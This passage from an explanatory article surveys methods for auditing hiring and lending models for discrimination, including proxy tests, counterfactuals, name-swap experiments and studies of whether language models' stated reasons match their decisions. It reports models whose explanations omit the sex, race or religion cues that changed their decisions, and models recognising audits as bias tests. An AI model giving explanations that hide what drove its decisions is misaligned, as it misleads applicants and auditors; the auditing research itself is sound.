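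The comparison can miss discrimination by the recruiters themselves. If they had marked down applicants from South because Black people live there, the penalty would appear in both models, and dropping race would change nothing. Grabowicz and colleagues say that developers must first correct any input affected by discrimination. An outside auditor may be unable to make the comparison, since it requires the training data, the applicants' race and permission to retrain the model.

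### Proxies in a single decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic instead of averages, so their method can examine one person's case. It relies on abductive explanations, which are sets of facts about a person that guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are, but would no longer do so if any fact were removed from the set. The software finds one by deleting each fact in turn and restoring it if the decision could then change. Deleting the facts in a different order may produce a different explanation.

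Earlier work counted a decision as biased if every such explanation contained the protected attribute. Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge, meaning rules about which combinations of facts occur among real people. In their version of a German credit dataset, no single woman wanted credit for a car, so anyone who is single and wants credit for a car must be a man. The software approved an applicant, Yahya. One explanation consisted of his age, savings, duration of last credit, wish to buy a car and being single. It does not include gender, but the only real people it covers are men, so Sonna and Grastien class it as proxy discrimination.

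Under Sonna and Grastien's definition, whether a feature is a proxy depends on the context. Being single reveals that an applicant is a man only if the applicant also wants credit for a car. The definition also requires certainty, so a postcode where 80% of applicants are Black would not qualify. And a rule learned from a dataset may reflect the dataset more than the world. Their other worked example, Hawa, is recorded as a single woman who wants credit for a car, a combination their rule excludes.

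Sonna and Grastien then use the notion of aptitude to ask whether the proxy is justified. An aptitude is a quality that matters for the task and does not depend on group, though it may show up differently in different groups. For example, a hiring screener might shortlist anyone who had captained a men's football team. Having been captain reveals sex, but it may also be evidence of leadership. By this standard, the decision would be fair if captaining a women's team guaranteed women the same result. Yahya's explanation is matched with one for women who share his age, savings and credit duration but are not single. The software approves those women too, so Sonna and Grastien judge his decision fair despite the proxy.

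Someone has to decide which facts express the same aptitude, and the logic provides no way to check that decision. The method is also a proof of concept, tested on a small network with every feature reduced to yes or no.

Combinations of identities cause a further difficulty. Suppose the screener from the previous section, which starts everyone at 106 points and subtracts 56 from Black applicants and 50 from women, has a pass mark of 60. Either attribute alone is enough to guarantee a Black woman's rejection, so she has two explanations. Neither attribute appears in both, so separate tests for race and gender bias find none. Sonna and Grastien suggest flagging a combined group only if the decision discriminates on both attributes, which would not help her. The auditor would have to treat race and gender as protected together, so that each explanation contained a protected fact.

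### When a proxy is also a qualification

Employers can object to all these methods on the grounds that an input may reveal race or sex and still be a good reason to hire someone. When Mougan and colleagues examined their inspectors on US income data, education was among the strongest proxies for race, but few employers would accept that they must therefore ignore it.

Frye and colleagues let the auditor declare some inputs legitimate. They simulated college admissions in which, as at Berkeley, women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In one version, department explained the whole gap between men's and women's admission rates. In another, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. The admission rates were almost the same in both versions, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the first and 64% and 36% in the second. They trained a model on each version and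 revealed department before gender, so that gender received credit only for what department left unexplained. The credit given to gender vanished in the first version but not in the second.

The result depends on which inputs the auditor declares legitimate. If the auditor of the invented screener declared postcode legitimate and revealed it first, race would get zero and the 20-point penalty would pass as fair. Grabowicz and colleagues criticise approaches of this kind for putting no limit on how much influence can pass through a permitted input, which is how banks were able to use neighbourhoods to deny loans by race. Their own comparison sets a limit, and only 5 of the 20 points remain when the model can account for race separately. Even those 5 points only reflect what past recruiters deducted. The employer would need evidence about job performance to show that a long commute makes anyone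 worse at the job.

Sharma proposes using accepted inputs as a benchmark. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but lenders and others have agreed to treat them as acceptable. An organisation could measure how much these scores reveal about group membership and set its threshold at that level. This is practical, but if an accepted input is itself unfair, every input that reveals no more than it does will also pass.

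Developers can keep part of the information in some inputs and discard the rest. In Sharma's example, a lender could cap the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A résumé screener could similarly treat everyone with more than 15 years' experience alike. It would still distinguish beginners from experienced applicants, but could no longer use a 35-year career to pick out people near retirement. If the employer objected that the extra years mattered, it could check by comparing how well people with 15 and 35 years' experience do the job.

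## Counterfactual explanations and matched-pair tests

A Shapley value explains a score, but a rejected applicant usually cares more about the decision. An auditor can check a counterfactual explanation of that decision by making the change it describes and rerunning the screener.

### Searching for the smallest change

Most tools look for the smallest change that works. In a formula that *ReasonX* takes from earlier work by Wachter and colleagues, the software searches for an alternative applicant x′ by solving

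min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the output she wanted and d is the distance between the two applicants. The first term penalises alternatives that miss the desired output, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The second term penalises alternatives that differ a lot from the real applicant.

The counterfactual that the software returns depends on how it measures distance. One option in ReasonX rescales every numerical feature so that the largest possible change counts as 1, and also counts any change of category as 1. For example, an invented screener requires six years' experience from women and four from men. A woman with five years would make the shortlist with one more year, or as a man. If experience ranges from 0 to 40 years, the extra year counts as 1/40 = 0.025, while the change of sex counts as 1. The software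 will recommend another year's experience, which is correct but hides the discrimination.

Developers often require explanations to be actionable, meaning that the applicant could make the suggested changes. The software then holds sex fixed and lets age only increase. This is sensible if the aim is to advise applicants, but it prevents the software from reporting that a woman would have succeeded if she were a man. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, drop the rule for this reason. Their example is an explanation in which the suggested change is to make the applicant's native language English, which nobody can act on but which is the kind of result an auditor wants to find.

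### Explicit and implicit bias

Goethals and colleagues call a bias explicit when changing only the protected attribute reverses the decision. They tested a model that predicts reoffending from data on juvenile offenders in Catalonia. Of the foreigners predicted to reoffend, 25% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been locals, while no local would have received a better prediction as a foreigner. This one-sided result is unlikely to come from erratic behaviour by the model.

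To look for implicit bias, which corresponds to indirect discrimination, Goethals and colleagues remove the protected attribute, retrain the model and compare which features appear in each group's counterfactual explanations. In the Catalan data, a change of "national group" then appeared more often in the explanations for foreigners than in those for locals. National group is an easy proxy to guess, but the same comparison could reveal one that nobody suspected.

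Suppose the résumé screener rejected 50 women and 50 men, and an unbroken career would have reversed the decision for 30 of the women but only 10 of the men (invented figures). The auditor could then challenge the use of career breaks as indirect discrimination. Goethals and colleagues leave the courts to decide whether the employer can justify that criterion.

They also worry about who chooses the explanations. A single decision can have many counterfactual explanations, so a company could publish only those that don't mention sex. Their software searches all possible explanations instead of relying on the first ones a tool returns, and they want independent auditors to run it.

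The developers of ReasonX looked for explicit bias in two models that use US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. For each of 1,000 people, they held everything fixed except one or two protected attributes and checked whether any change to those attributes would reverse the prediction. One model was a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The other was a decision tree trained to imitate a more complex model. A tree's depth is the maximum number of questions used to sort one person.

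| People whose prediction could be reversed | Decision tree, depth 3 | Decision tree, depth 5 | Imitation tree, depth 3 | Imitation tree, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By changing race | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By changing age | 4.3% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| By changing sex | 0% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| By changing age and sex | 4.3% | 17.5% | 13.2% | 10.1% |

Changing two attributes at once reversed some predictions that changing either one alone did not. In the imitation tree of depth 5, changing age alone reversed 4.2% of predictions and changing sex alone reversed 4.8%, so the single changes together reversed at most 9.0%. Changing both reversed 10.1%, so at least 11 of the 1,000 people had a prediction that reversed only when both changed. Changing race along with either attribute made no difference.

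The developers concluded that the plain decision tree depended more on protected attributes than the imitation tree did. This holds at depth 5, but at depth 3 the imitation tree depended on them more. The depth-5 imitation tree also disagreed with the complex model on about 5% of cases. That is as large as the effect of sex found in the tree, so the effect may not exist in the complex model. The test counted reversals in both directions, so it doesn't show which sex the models favoured. It also ignored proxies, so the zeros for race don't show that race had no influence.

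Changing a person's sex may change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision itself. A screener might reject a woman for her career break and a similar man for his missing certificate. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, compare each person's feature attributions with those of a counterpart built from nearest neighbours. They find substantial differences on credit, income and mortgage data in models that met standards for fair outcomes. As with the inspector test, different attributions do not necessarily amount to discrimination in law.

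### Names on résumés

A plain-text résumé has no column for race or sex, so an auditor has to change the cues that reveal them. Economists developed this method to test human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They gave each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name at random, so that the two groups would be equally strong on average. Employers who called back reached a voicemail message recorded by someone of the matching race and sex.

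Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* reports about one callback for every 10 résumés with white names and one for every 15 with Black names, a gap as large as the benefit of eight more years' experience. Improving a résumé also raised callbacks more for white names. Most applications got no reply, so the absolute gap was about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points when they compared applications to the same employer.

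A language model can read the same résumé under two names separately, whereas sending both versions to an employer would arouse suspicion. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they audited fourteen models by swapping names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models they tested favoured women, with the largest gap (5.80 points) in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

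Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first overcorrected the bias against Black applicants and then moved closer to neutrality. The dates fit this explanation, but the study included only one model from before the reversal and did not examine how any developer trained its models. It also used a single prompt requiring a one-word answer.

### Which cue changed the decision

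A real résumé usually contains several identity cues. Keita and colleagues varied names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words together in their salary test, and all five models gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. To find out which cues were responsible, they combined each kind of name line with each set of descriptive words on 300 résumés, so that "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" could be "empathetic" and "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" could be "decisive".

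| Increase in estimated salary | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptive words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (within chance) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

These figures come from models told to act as an ordinary recruiter. With GPT-4o-mini, the male name line made no detectable difference, so the descriptive words may explain all of its $899 salary gap. With DeepSeek, the name line accounts for more than half of the gap. When the models played a senior expert with fairness training, the name line had a detectable effect only in Llama, but the descriptive words still raised estimates in all four models.

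Whether to hold the descriptive words fixed depends on the claim being tested. They should stay the same if the auditor wants to know whether the screener treats a woman worse than a man with an identical résumé. But if women tend to describe themselves as supportive and men as decisive, a screener that rewards "decisive" could disadvantage women whatever name is on the résumé. Some of the words, such as "business leader", could also pass for qualifications, and an employer would probably use that as a defence.

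Indicating gender with pronouns can also produce different results from indicating it with names. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models with 120 résumés. One experiment used typically male and female names, and another put pronouns after gender-neutral names. For two of the models, LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral, the pay gap between men and women was about twice as large with pronouns as with names. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, although most models offered them less pay.

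A model's bias can depend on the wording of the job advertisement as much as on the résumé. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, stated each candidate's race or gender and varied the wording of the advertisement. They asked six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Some advertisements used "agentic" words such as "competitive", and others used "communal" words such as "supportive". Women averaged 7.53 for the communal advertisements and 6.72 for the agentic ones, while men averaged 7.11 and 6.85. The models therefore favored women for the communal advertisements and slightly favored men for the agentic ones, so an auditor who used only one kind would have missed the reversal.

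For race, they compared advertisements that welcomed under-represented groups with advertisements that used coded language such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Average recommendation | Inclusive advertisement | Coded advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black candidates | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic candidates | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian candidates | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the coded language as a penalty on non-white candidates, because those candidates' scores fell furthest. However, white candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds of advertisement. The coded language removed most of the other groups' advantage over them. Comparing each group only with its own earlier score would not show this.

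### How much the audit's design matters

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question explains why audits disagree. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, asking each model to rate applications from 1 to 5, make yes-or-no decisions and rank four candidates.

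They found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants averaged 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage in Lukk's study. The gap in shortlisting decisions was 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The ranking test shows how a test's design can prevent an auditor from finding anything. The instructions allowed ties, and the models ranked the four candidates as equal every time their applications were identical except for the names. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. An auditor can't tell from these ties whether the models were hiding a preference or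 had no grounds for choosing.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. No single request then looked like a comparison of races, and only 2% of the models' open-ended answers called it a bias test. The effect of race could still be calculated across many requests. (Whether a model mentions the cue when it explains its choice is a separate question.)

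In these disguised rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

Changing the wording of the instructions changed Black applicants' ratings by only 0.01 of a point when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications. An earlier comparison had shown an apparent drop of 0.32, but Black names happened to be on weaker applications in the smaller sample used for this test. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Neither wording nor question format measurably changed the demographic gaps, while list order and an unbalanced sample could have created a false gap.

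The tests' failure to find bias also has limits, because they used only 12 base profiles in each field and five name pairs for each combination of race and gender. With extra hiring data, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They could not rule out penalties of up to 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 places in triage.

### What else a name reveals

Names carry information about more than race and sex. Keita and colleagues cite research that people also infer education, income and citizenship from them. First names go in and out of fashion, so they also reveal age. A test that compared "Dorothy" with "Jayden" would vary the applicant's apparent age as well as sex, and an employer could reasonably object that the result might reflect age bias. Choosing names that were common in the same birth years would avoid this.

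Class is harder to separate from race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their experiment, but a language model may have learned different associations. An auditor could choose Black and white names that people associate with the same level of education. The test would then reveal less about how the model treats applicants whose names are both distinctively Black and associated with poverty. Anyone who thinks such associations are part of what race means would also object to removing them.

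If a test uses only a few names, its result depends on those names. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each group, each on at most 12 résumés. Titles can also carry unintended information. "Mrs." indicates that a woman is married, and using it instead of "Ms." changed GPT-3.5's salary gap by $570 when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

They also checked whether models recognised the intended identities in 504 complete profiles. Four models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but recognised Native American applicants in 48% of cases and white applicants in only 8%. When they failed, they usually answered "cannot tell". Comparing "Black" and "white" versions of a profile may therefore mean comparing applicants whose race the model recognises with applicants whose race it doesn't.

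### Separating the paths to a decision

Matched pairs usually hold qualifications fixed, so they can't show how much of a gap between real groups comes from differences in qualifications. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 artificial résumés that reproduce patterns in the US population, including differences in education and experience between groups. They gave each applicant a first name based on sex and age and a surname based on race. Models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for one of five occupations.

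Yu and colleagues split the effect of sex or race on the score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

Education and years of experience count as qualifications, and name and address count as proxies. The direct effect is what remains when qualifications and proxies are both held at the values they would have for the comparison group. Because qualifications and proxies can influence each other, the effect attributed to each may depend on which one changes first. Yu and colleagues average over the two orders, much as a Shapley value does.

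Direct and indirect effects can cancel. In an invented example, being a man raises an applicant's score by 3 points directly but lowers it by 2 through qualifications and 1 through proxies, so men and women have the same average score. Yu and colleagues found direct and indirect effects that largely cancelled in 6 of their 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 combinations. In 6 others, only qualifications had a significant effect, which an employer might be able to defend.

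The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumés did not state race or sex and had no photograph. They infer that the models predicted these attributes from details such as names and used the predictions. But an effect that works through a name should count as a proxy effect. One possible explanation is that the analysis merged rare categories to make the estimates more stable. If it merged names, some of the information in a particular name could be counted in the direct effect. Another is that hardly any men in the data have typically female names, so there is little evidence about how the models would score them.

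Yu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on models with known biases. They also acknowledge that their division into qualifications and proxies is only one option. If years of experience are partly a proxy for sex, treating them as a neutral qualification would excuse some of the disadvantage an auditor wants to find.

### Planning a matched-pair test

An auditor also has to decide how many pairs to use. Only the pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions contribute to the gap. If D is the share of such pairs and n is the total number of pairs, the margin of error is roughly

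1.96 × √(D / n).

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs, and it gave different decisions within 5.8% of them, so the margin of error was about 0.3 percentage points. With 500 pairs, the margin would have been 2.1 points, and an audit would have missed the model's 2.12-point bias about half the time. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 8,900 pairs.

The auditor should start with the employer's own prompt and real job advertisements, since those produce the decisions that applicants receive. Testing other prompt wordings then shows whether the result holds more generally. Instructions can affect the result. Keita and colleagues found that telling models to judge by the name alone widened the salary gap in eight of ten combinations of model and recruiter role. Every name should appear with every résumé and every wording, so that no group gets weaker applications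 by accident. The auditor also needs some pairs with two names from the same group, to measure how erratic the model's answers are.

With 200 résumés, 10 pairs of names and three wordings, this design produces 6,000 pairs. They provide less information than 6,000 pairs built from separate résumés, because a résumé close to the pass mark may switch between passing and failing under many different names. The formula would then overstate the result's precision. Gao and colleagues faced a similar problem and resampled whole job postings instead of single pairs when they calculated their margins of error. An auditor could likewise resample whole résumés.

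## Comparing a language model's stated reasons with its decisions

A language model that screens résumés can also write out its reasons. If a matched-pair test shows that a cue changed the decision, an auditor can check whether the model mentioned it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only their sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never sex.

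One explanation favoured the younger woman for her problem-solving, and another favoured the older woman for her experience. Both are sensible reasons to hire a nurse, so someone who read only one explanation would have no cause to doubt it.

A language model's chain of thought is an output, so the cues that bias its decision can also influence its stated reasoning. The reasoning looks like an explanation because it comes before the answer, discusses the facts of the case and leads up to the decision. On a hard problem, the model may need to write out the steps to reach the answer. But a name might lead a screening model to describe a career break as a serious concern instead of a minor one. The rejection then follows from that description, and the name never appears in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues gave one of the first demonstrations of this in 2023. They added weak evidence to questions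 about stereotypes, and models used it to justify choices that reflected social bias.

### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

Audits that swap names start with a bias that the auditor already suspects. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unverbalized biases. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Group the applications by similarity, pick 30 varied ones and ask a language model to suggest factors that might sway a biased reader. This model does not see the tested model's decisions.
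2. Have a language model write two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it. Another model rates a sample of the pairs, and the factor survives only if at least 75% of them isolate it well.
3. Run the tested model on the original applications. Drop any factor that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
4. Run the tested model on the pairs. Drop the factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.
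5. Test whether those different decisions lean in one direction more than chance would explain.

A factor counts as cited only if it plays a part in the model's argument. Repeating that an applicant speaks Spanish doesn't count, but dismissing that fact as irrelevant does.

The quality check in step 2 removed 167 of the 257 factors proposed for hiring, including age. To make applicants seem older, the software added jobs from twenty years earlier, and to make them seem younger, it compressed their careers into three years. This changed their experience as well as their age, so none of the sampled pairs passed. The hiring results therefore do not measure the effect of signalling age this way, and an employer could not use them to answer a claim like the one against Workday.

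### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor makes 2,500 pairs of résumés that differ only in whether the applicant volunteers at a church or a mosque (all figures are invented). The screener treats both versions alike in 2,150 pairs. In 220 pairs it shortlists only the church version, and in 130 only the mosque version. The shortlisting rate is therefore (220 − 130) / 2,500 = 3.6 percentage points higher for the church version.

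McNemar's test uses only the 350 pairs in which the decision flipped. If the cue made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (220 − 130) / √350 ≈ 4.8.

Chance would produce a lean this strong less than twice in a million tests. For a single test, researchers usually require z to be above 1.96, a threshold that chance exceeds 5% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues run many tests, so they limit false alarms with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors. With 100 factors, z must exceed about 3.5, and the invented result still does.

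The auditor then reads the reasoning for the 350 flipped pairs. If the screener cited religion in 40 of them (11%), the bias counts as unverbalized. It would not count as unverbalized if the screener cited religion in more than 105 (30%).

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the pairs in growing batches and stopped early when the answer was clear, which cut the cost by about a third. The whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 for each bias it found.

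### What seven models left out

The tests covered seven models released in 2025, using real résumés for a software job and artificial loan and university applications. The table shows only unverbalized biases, in percentage points.

| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Favoured women in 5 models, by 2.8 to 5.1 | Favoured Black applicants in 5 models, by 2.7 to 5.1 | Fluent Spanish (1 model, 4.0) |
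| Loans | Favoured women in 5 models, by 1.5 to 2.8 | Favoured minorities in 2 models, by 2.0 to 6.0 | Minority religion (1 model, 3.7); good English (3 models, 2.1 to 4.8); formal tone (2 models, 3.3 to 4.4) |
| University admissions | Favoured women in 3 models, by 2.6 to 6.0 | Favoured minorities in 4 models, by 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

The religious bias appeared in Claude Sonnet 4. Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion shifted the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version but decided that good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other.

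Another pair concerned a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude found the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it called him African American, Claude described the income as strong and approved the loan. The suspicion of fraud is reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two responses are compared. But this one decision might have changed by chance, because the models ran with some randomness. The results across 1,490 pairs are better evidence. Claude approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where its decision changed.

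Every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured minorities. Like Gao and colleagues, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected an older bias, but they could not test this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) offers some evidence. It compares 9 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with 20 models that developers had also trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-trained models, the estimated advantage of being a woman was 5.5 times as large, and the advantage of being Black was 4.9 times as large. But the weight on education was 6.4 times as large, so these models may respond more strongly to everything in a profile. The penalty for disability also doubled, which overcorrection would not explain.

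The preference for Spanish came from QwQ-32B, although the job did not require the language. Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each, to find out whether Spanish was acting as a skill or as a cue to ethnicity. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in every model. French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. They think this points to an ethnic or cultural component. However, the samples were small, and Spanish is probably more useful to an American employer than French or German. A better test would combine each language with Hispanic and non-Hispanic names.

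The table omits some larger effects because they appeared in the models' stated reasons. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but 79% of the model's responses cited it. An auditor needs those results too, since an employer can discriminate even when the reason is stated.

Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unverbalized biases, partly because it often mentioned identity in its responses. For one race factor in admissions, it cited race in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it inferred from a name that an applicant belonged to a minority and counted this in her favour.

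### Six versions of gender

The hiring test included six versions of "gender" because the software had proposed several ways to vary it. Some pairs swapped the pronouns after the applicant's name, others changed the first name, and others added a label, as in "male Director of Information Technology". In Claude Sonnet 4, four versions revealed unverbalized biases of 2.8, 2.8, 3.2 and 5.1 points in favour of women. The procedure discarded the other two because the model cited gender too often.

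The same model's stated reasons therefore mentioned gender in some cases and not in others, within the same task. An explicit label might prompt a mention of gender where a first name does not, though the study did not test this explanation. The exact wording of the pairs also affects the results. When the researchers had one gender version rewritten from scratch three times, its effect on Gemma 3 12B was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

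An auditor who reported a single result for "gender" would have to average over these differences or choose one version. A more accurate report would state how much the model favoured women when pronouns revealed their sex and, separately, how often it gave their sex as a reason. In the terms of Mossé and colleagues, a broad gender variable that covers all six versions does not reliably predict the model's decisions or stated reasons.

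In one of the race pairs, the software replaced Geoffrey Sullivan with Keisha Sullivan in one version and Emily Sullivan in the other, so it compared a Black woman with a white woman even though the original applicant was a man. The procedure also varies only one factor at a time, so it cannot distinguish a bias that affects only Black women from separate effects of race and gender.

### How much an omission proves

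Setting the threshold at 30% makes little difference to the results, since only about 8% of the factors tested in pairs had citation rates between 20% and 40%. A more serious problem is that many flips may have nothing to do with the factor. In the invented example, 130 flips in each direction cancel out and could all be due to chance, which leaves 90 attributable to the cue. A screener that cited religion in exactly those 90 pairs would disclose every decision the cue had changed. Yet its citation rate would be 90/350, or 26%, which is below the threshold, so the procedure would still report an unverbalized bias.

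The finding about religion and loans is close to this case. The published figures imply about 350 flips, with a surplus of about 92 in favour of minority religions. Full disclosure might therefore require Claude to cite religion in only 26% of the flips, and it did so in 12.4%, about half that rate. The finding about ethnicity and loans is much stronger, because the surplus was more than half of roughly 150 flips and Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of them.

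Language models also did most of the judging. GPT-5-mini decided whether a response cited a factor, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 84% of 100 responses. It more often counted a passing mention as a reason than missed a real one, so its mistakes tend to make the procedure miss biases rather than report false ones. The researchers also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour certain applicants. The procedure found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state. In all six misses, GPT-5-mini had wrongly decided that the model cited the factor.

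GPT-5-mini can also miss a reason that the screening model gives indirectly. Some race pairs added membership of a historically Black fraternity as a cue. If the screening model cited this membership as evidence of leadership, its explanation would include the cue without mentioning race.

The software can generate applicants with rare combinations of traits, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a model's response to them may not carry over to ordinary applicants. The hiring test used a single software job, so we can't tell from it whether the models prefer women in general or only for that kind of work. This is worth checking because Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results changed with the wording of the advertisement.

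Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair. The procedure measures the size of the shift and identifies the reason missing from the model's explanation, but it does not determine whether the shift is fair. For example, a bank might defend a preference for formally written applications by arguing that formality shows care, and a claimant might reply that formal English is a proxy for national origin.

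### Comparing the size of an effect with how often the model cites it

For each concept in a question, Matton and colleagues estimate how much a model's answers shift when the concept changes and how often its explanations imply that the concept mattered. Their faithfulness score, which uses no threshold, is the correlation between these two quantities. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that influence the answers.

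In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
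| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their estimate also draws on the other questions.

The influence that GPT-4o left out of its explanations was partly caution. It nearly always answered "undetermined" and said that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the model frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Its reluctance to judge must have depended partly on the mention of wealth, so an unstated influence can come from a safeguard as well as from a stereotype.

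Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide margins of error. But GPT-3.5's explanations omitted the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, so an auditor looking for discrimination should not choose a model by this score alone. The method also assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, an assumption that critics reject for race.

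Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. At 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in the answers' bias, so checking the reasoning for bias is a poor substitute for testing the decisions.

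The tone of an explanation can also be misleading. When Keita and colleagues replaced the female-coded descriptive words on a résumé with male-coded ones, the share of warm adjectives in Mistral's explanations fell by 5.3 percentage points. Excluding words that the model could have copied from the résumé reduced this drop to 2.1 points. Changing only the name, title and pronouns did not detectably change the warmth of the explanations, although it had raised Mistral's salary estimates.

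### Whether more reasoning helps

Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found less bias than Karvonen and Marks had found on the same résumés, and think written reasoning may have reduced it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another hiring audit, therefore compares prompts that require a short explanation with prompts that don't.

Reasoning models receive extra training to reason at length before they answer. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which these models acknowledged artificial hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. To see whether reasoning models also disclose more of what influences their loan decisions, they compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built from the same base. In each model, they excluded 97% of the factors that significantly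 affected decisions because the model had cited them, and they found three unverbalized biases. Both models favoured minorities. The reasoning model also favoured women, and the ordinary model also favoured formal writing. This is only one pair of models on one task, but it suggests that a model can acknowledge an obvious hint and still not mention an applicant's sex.

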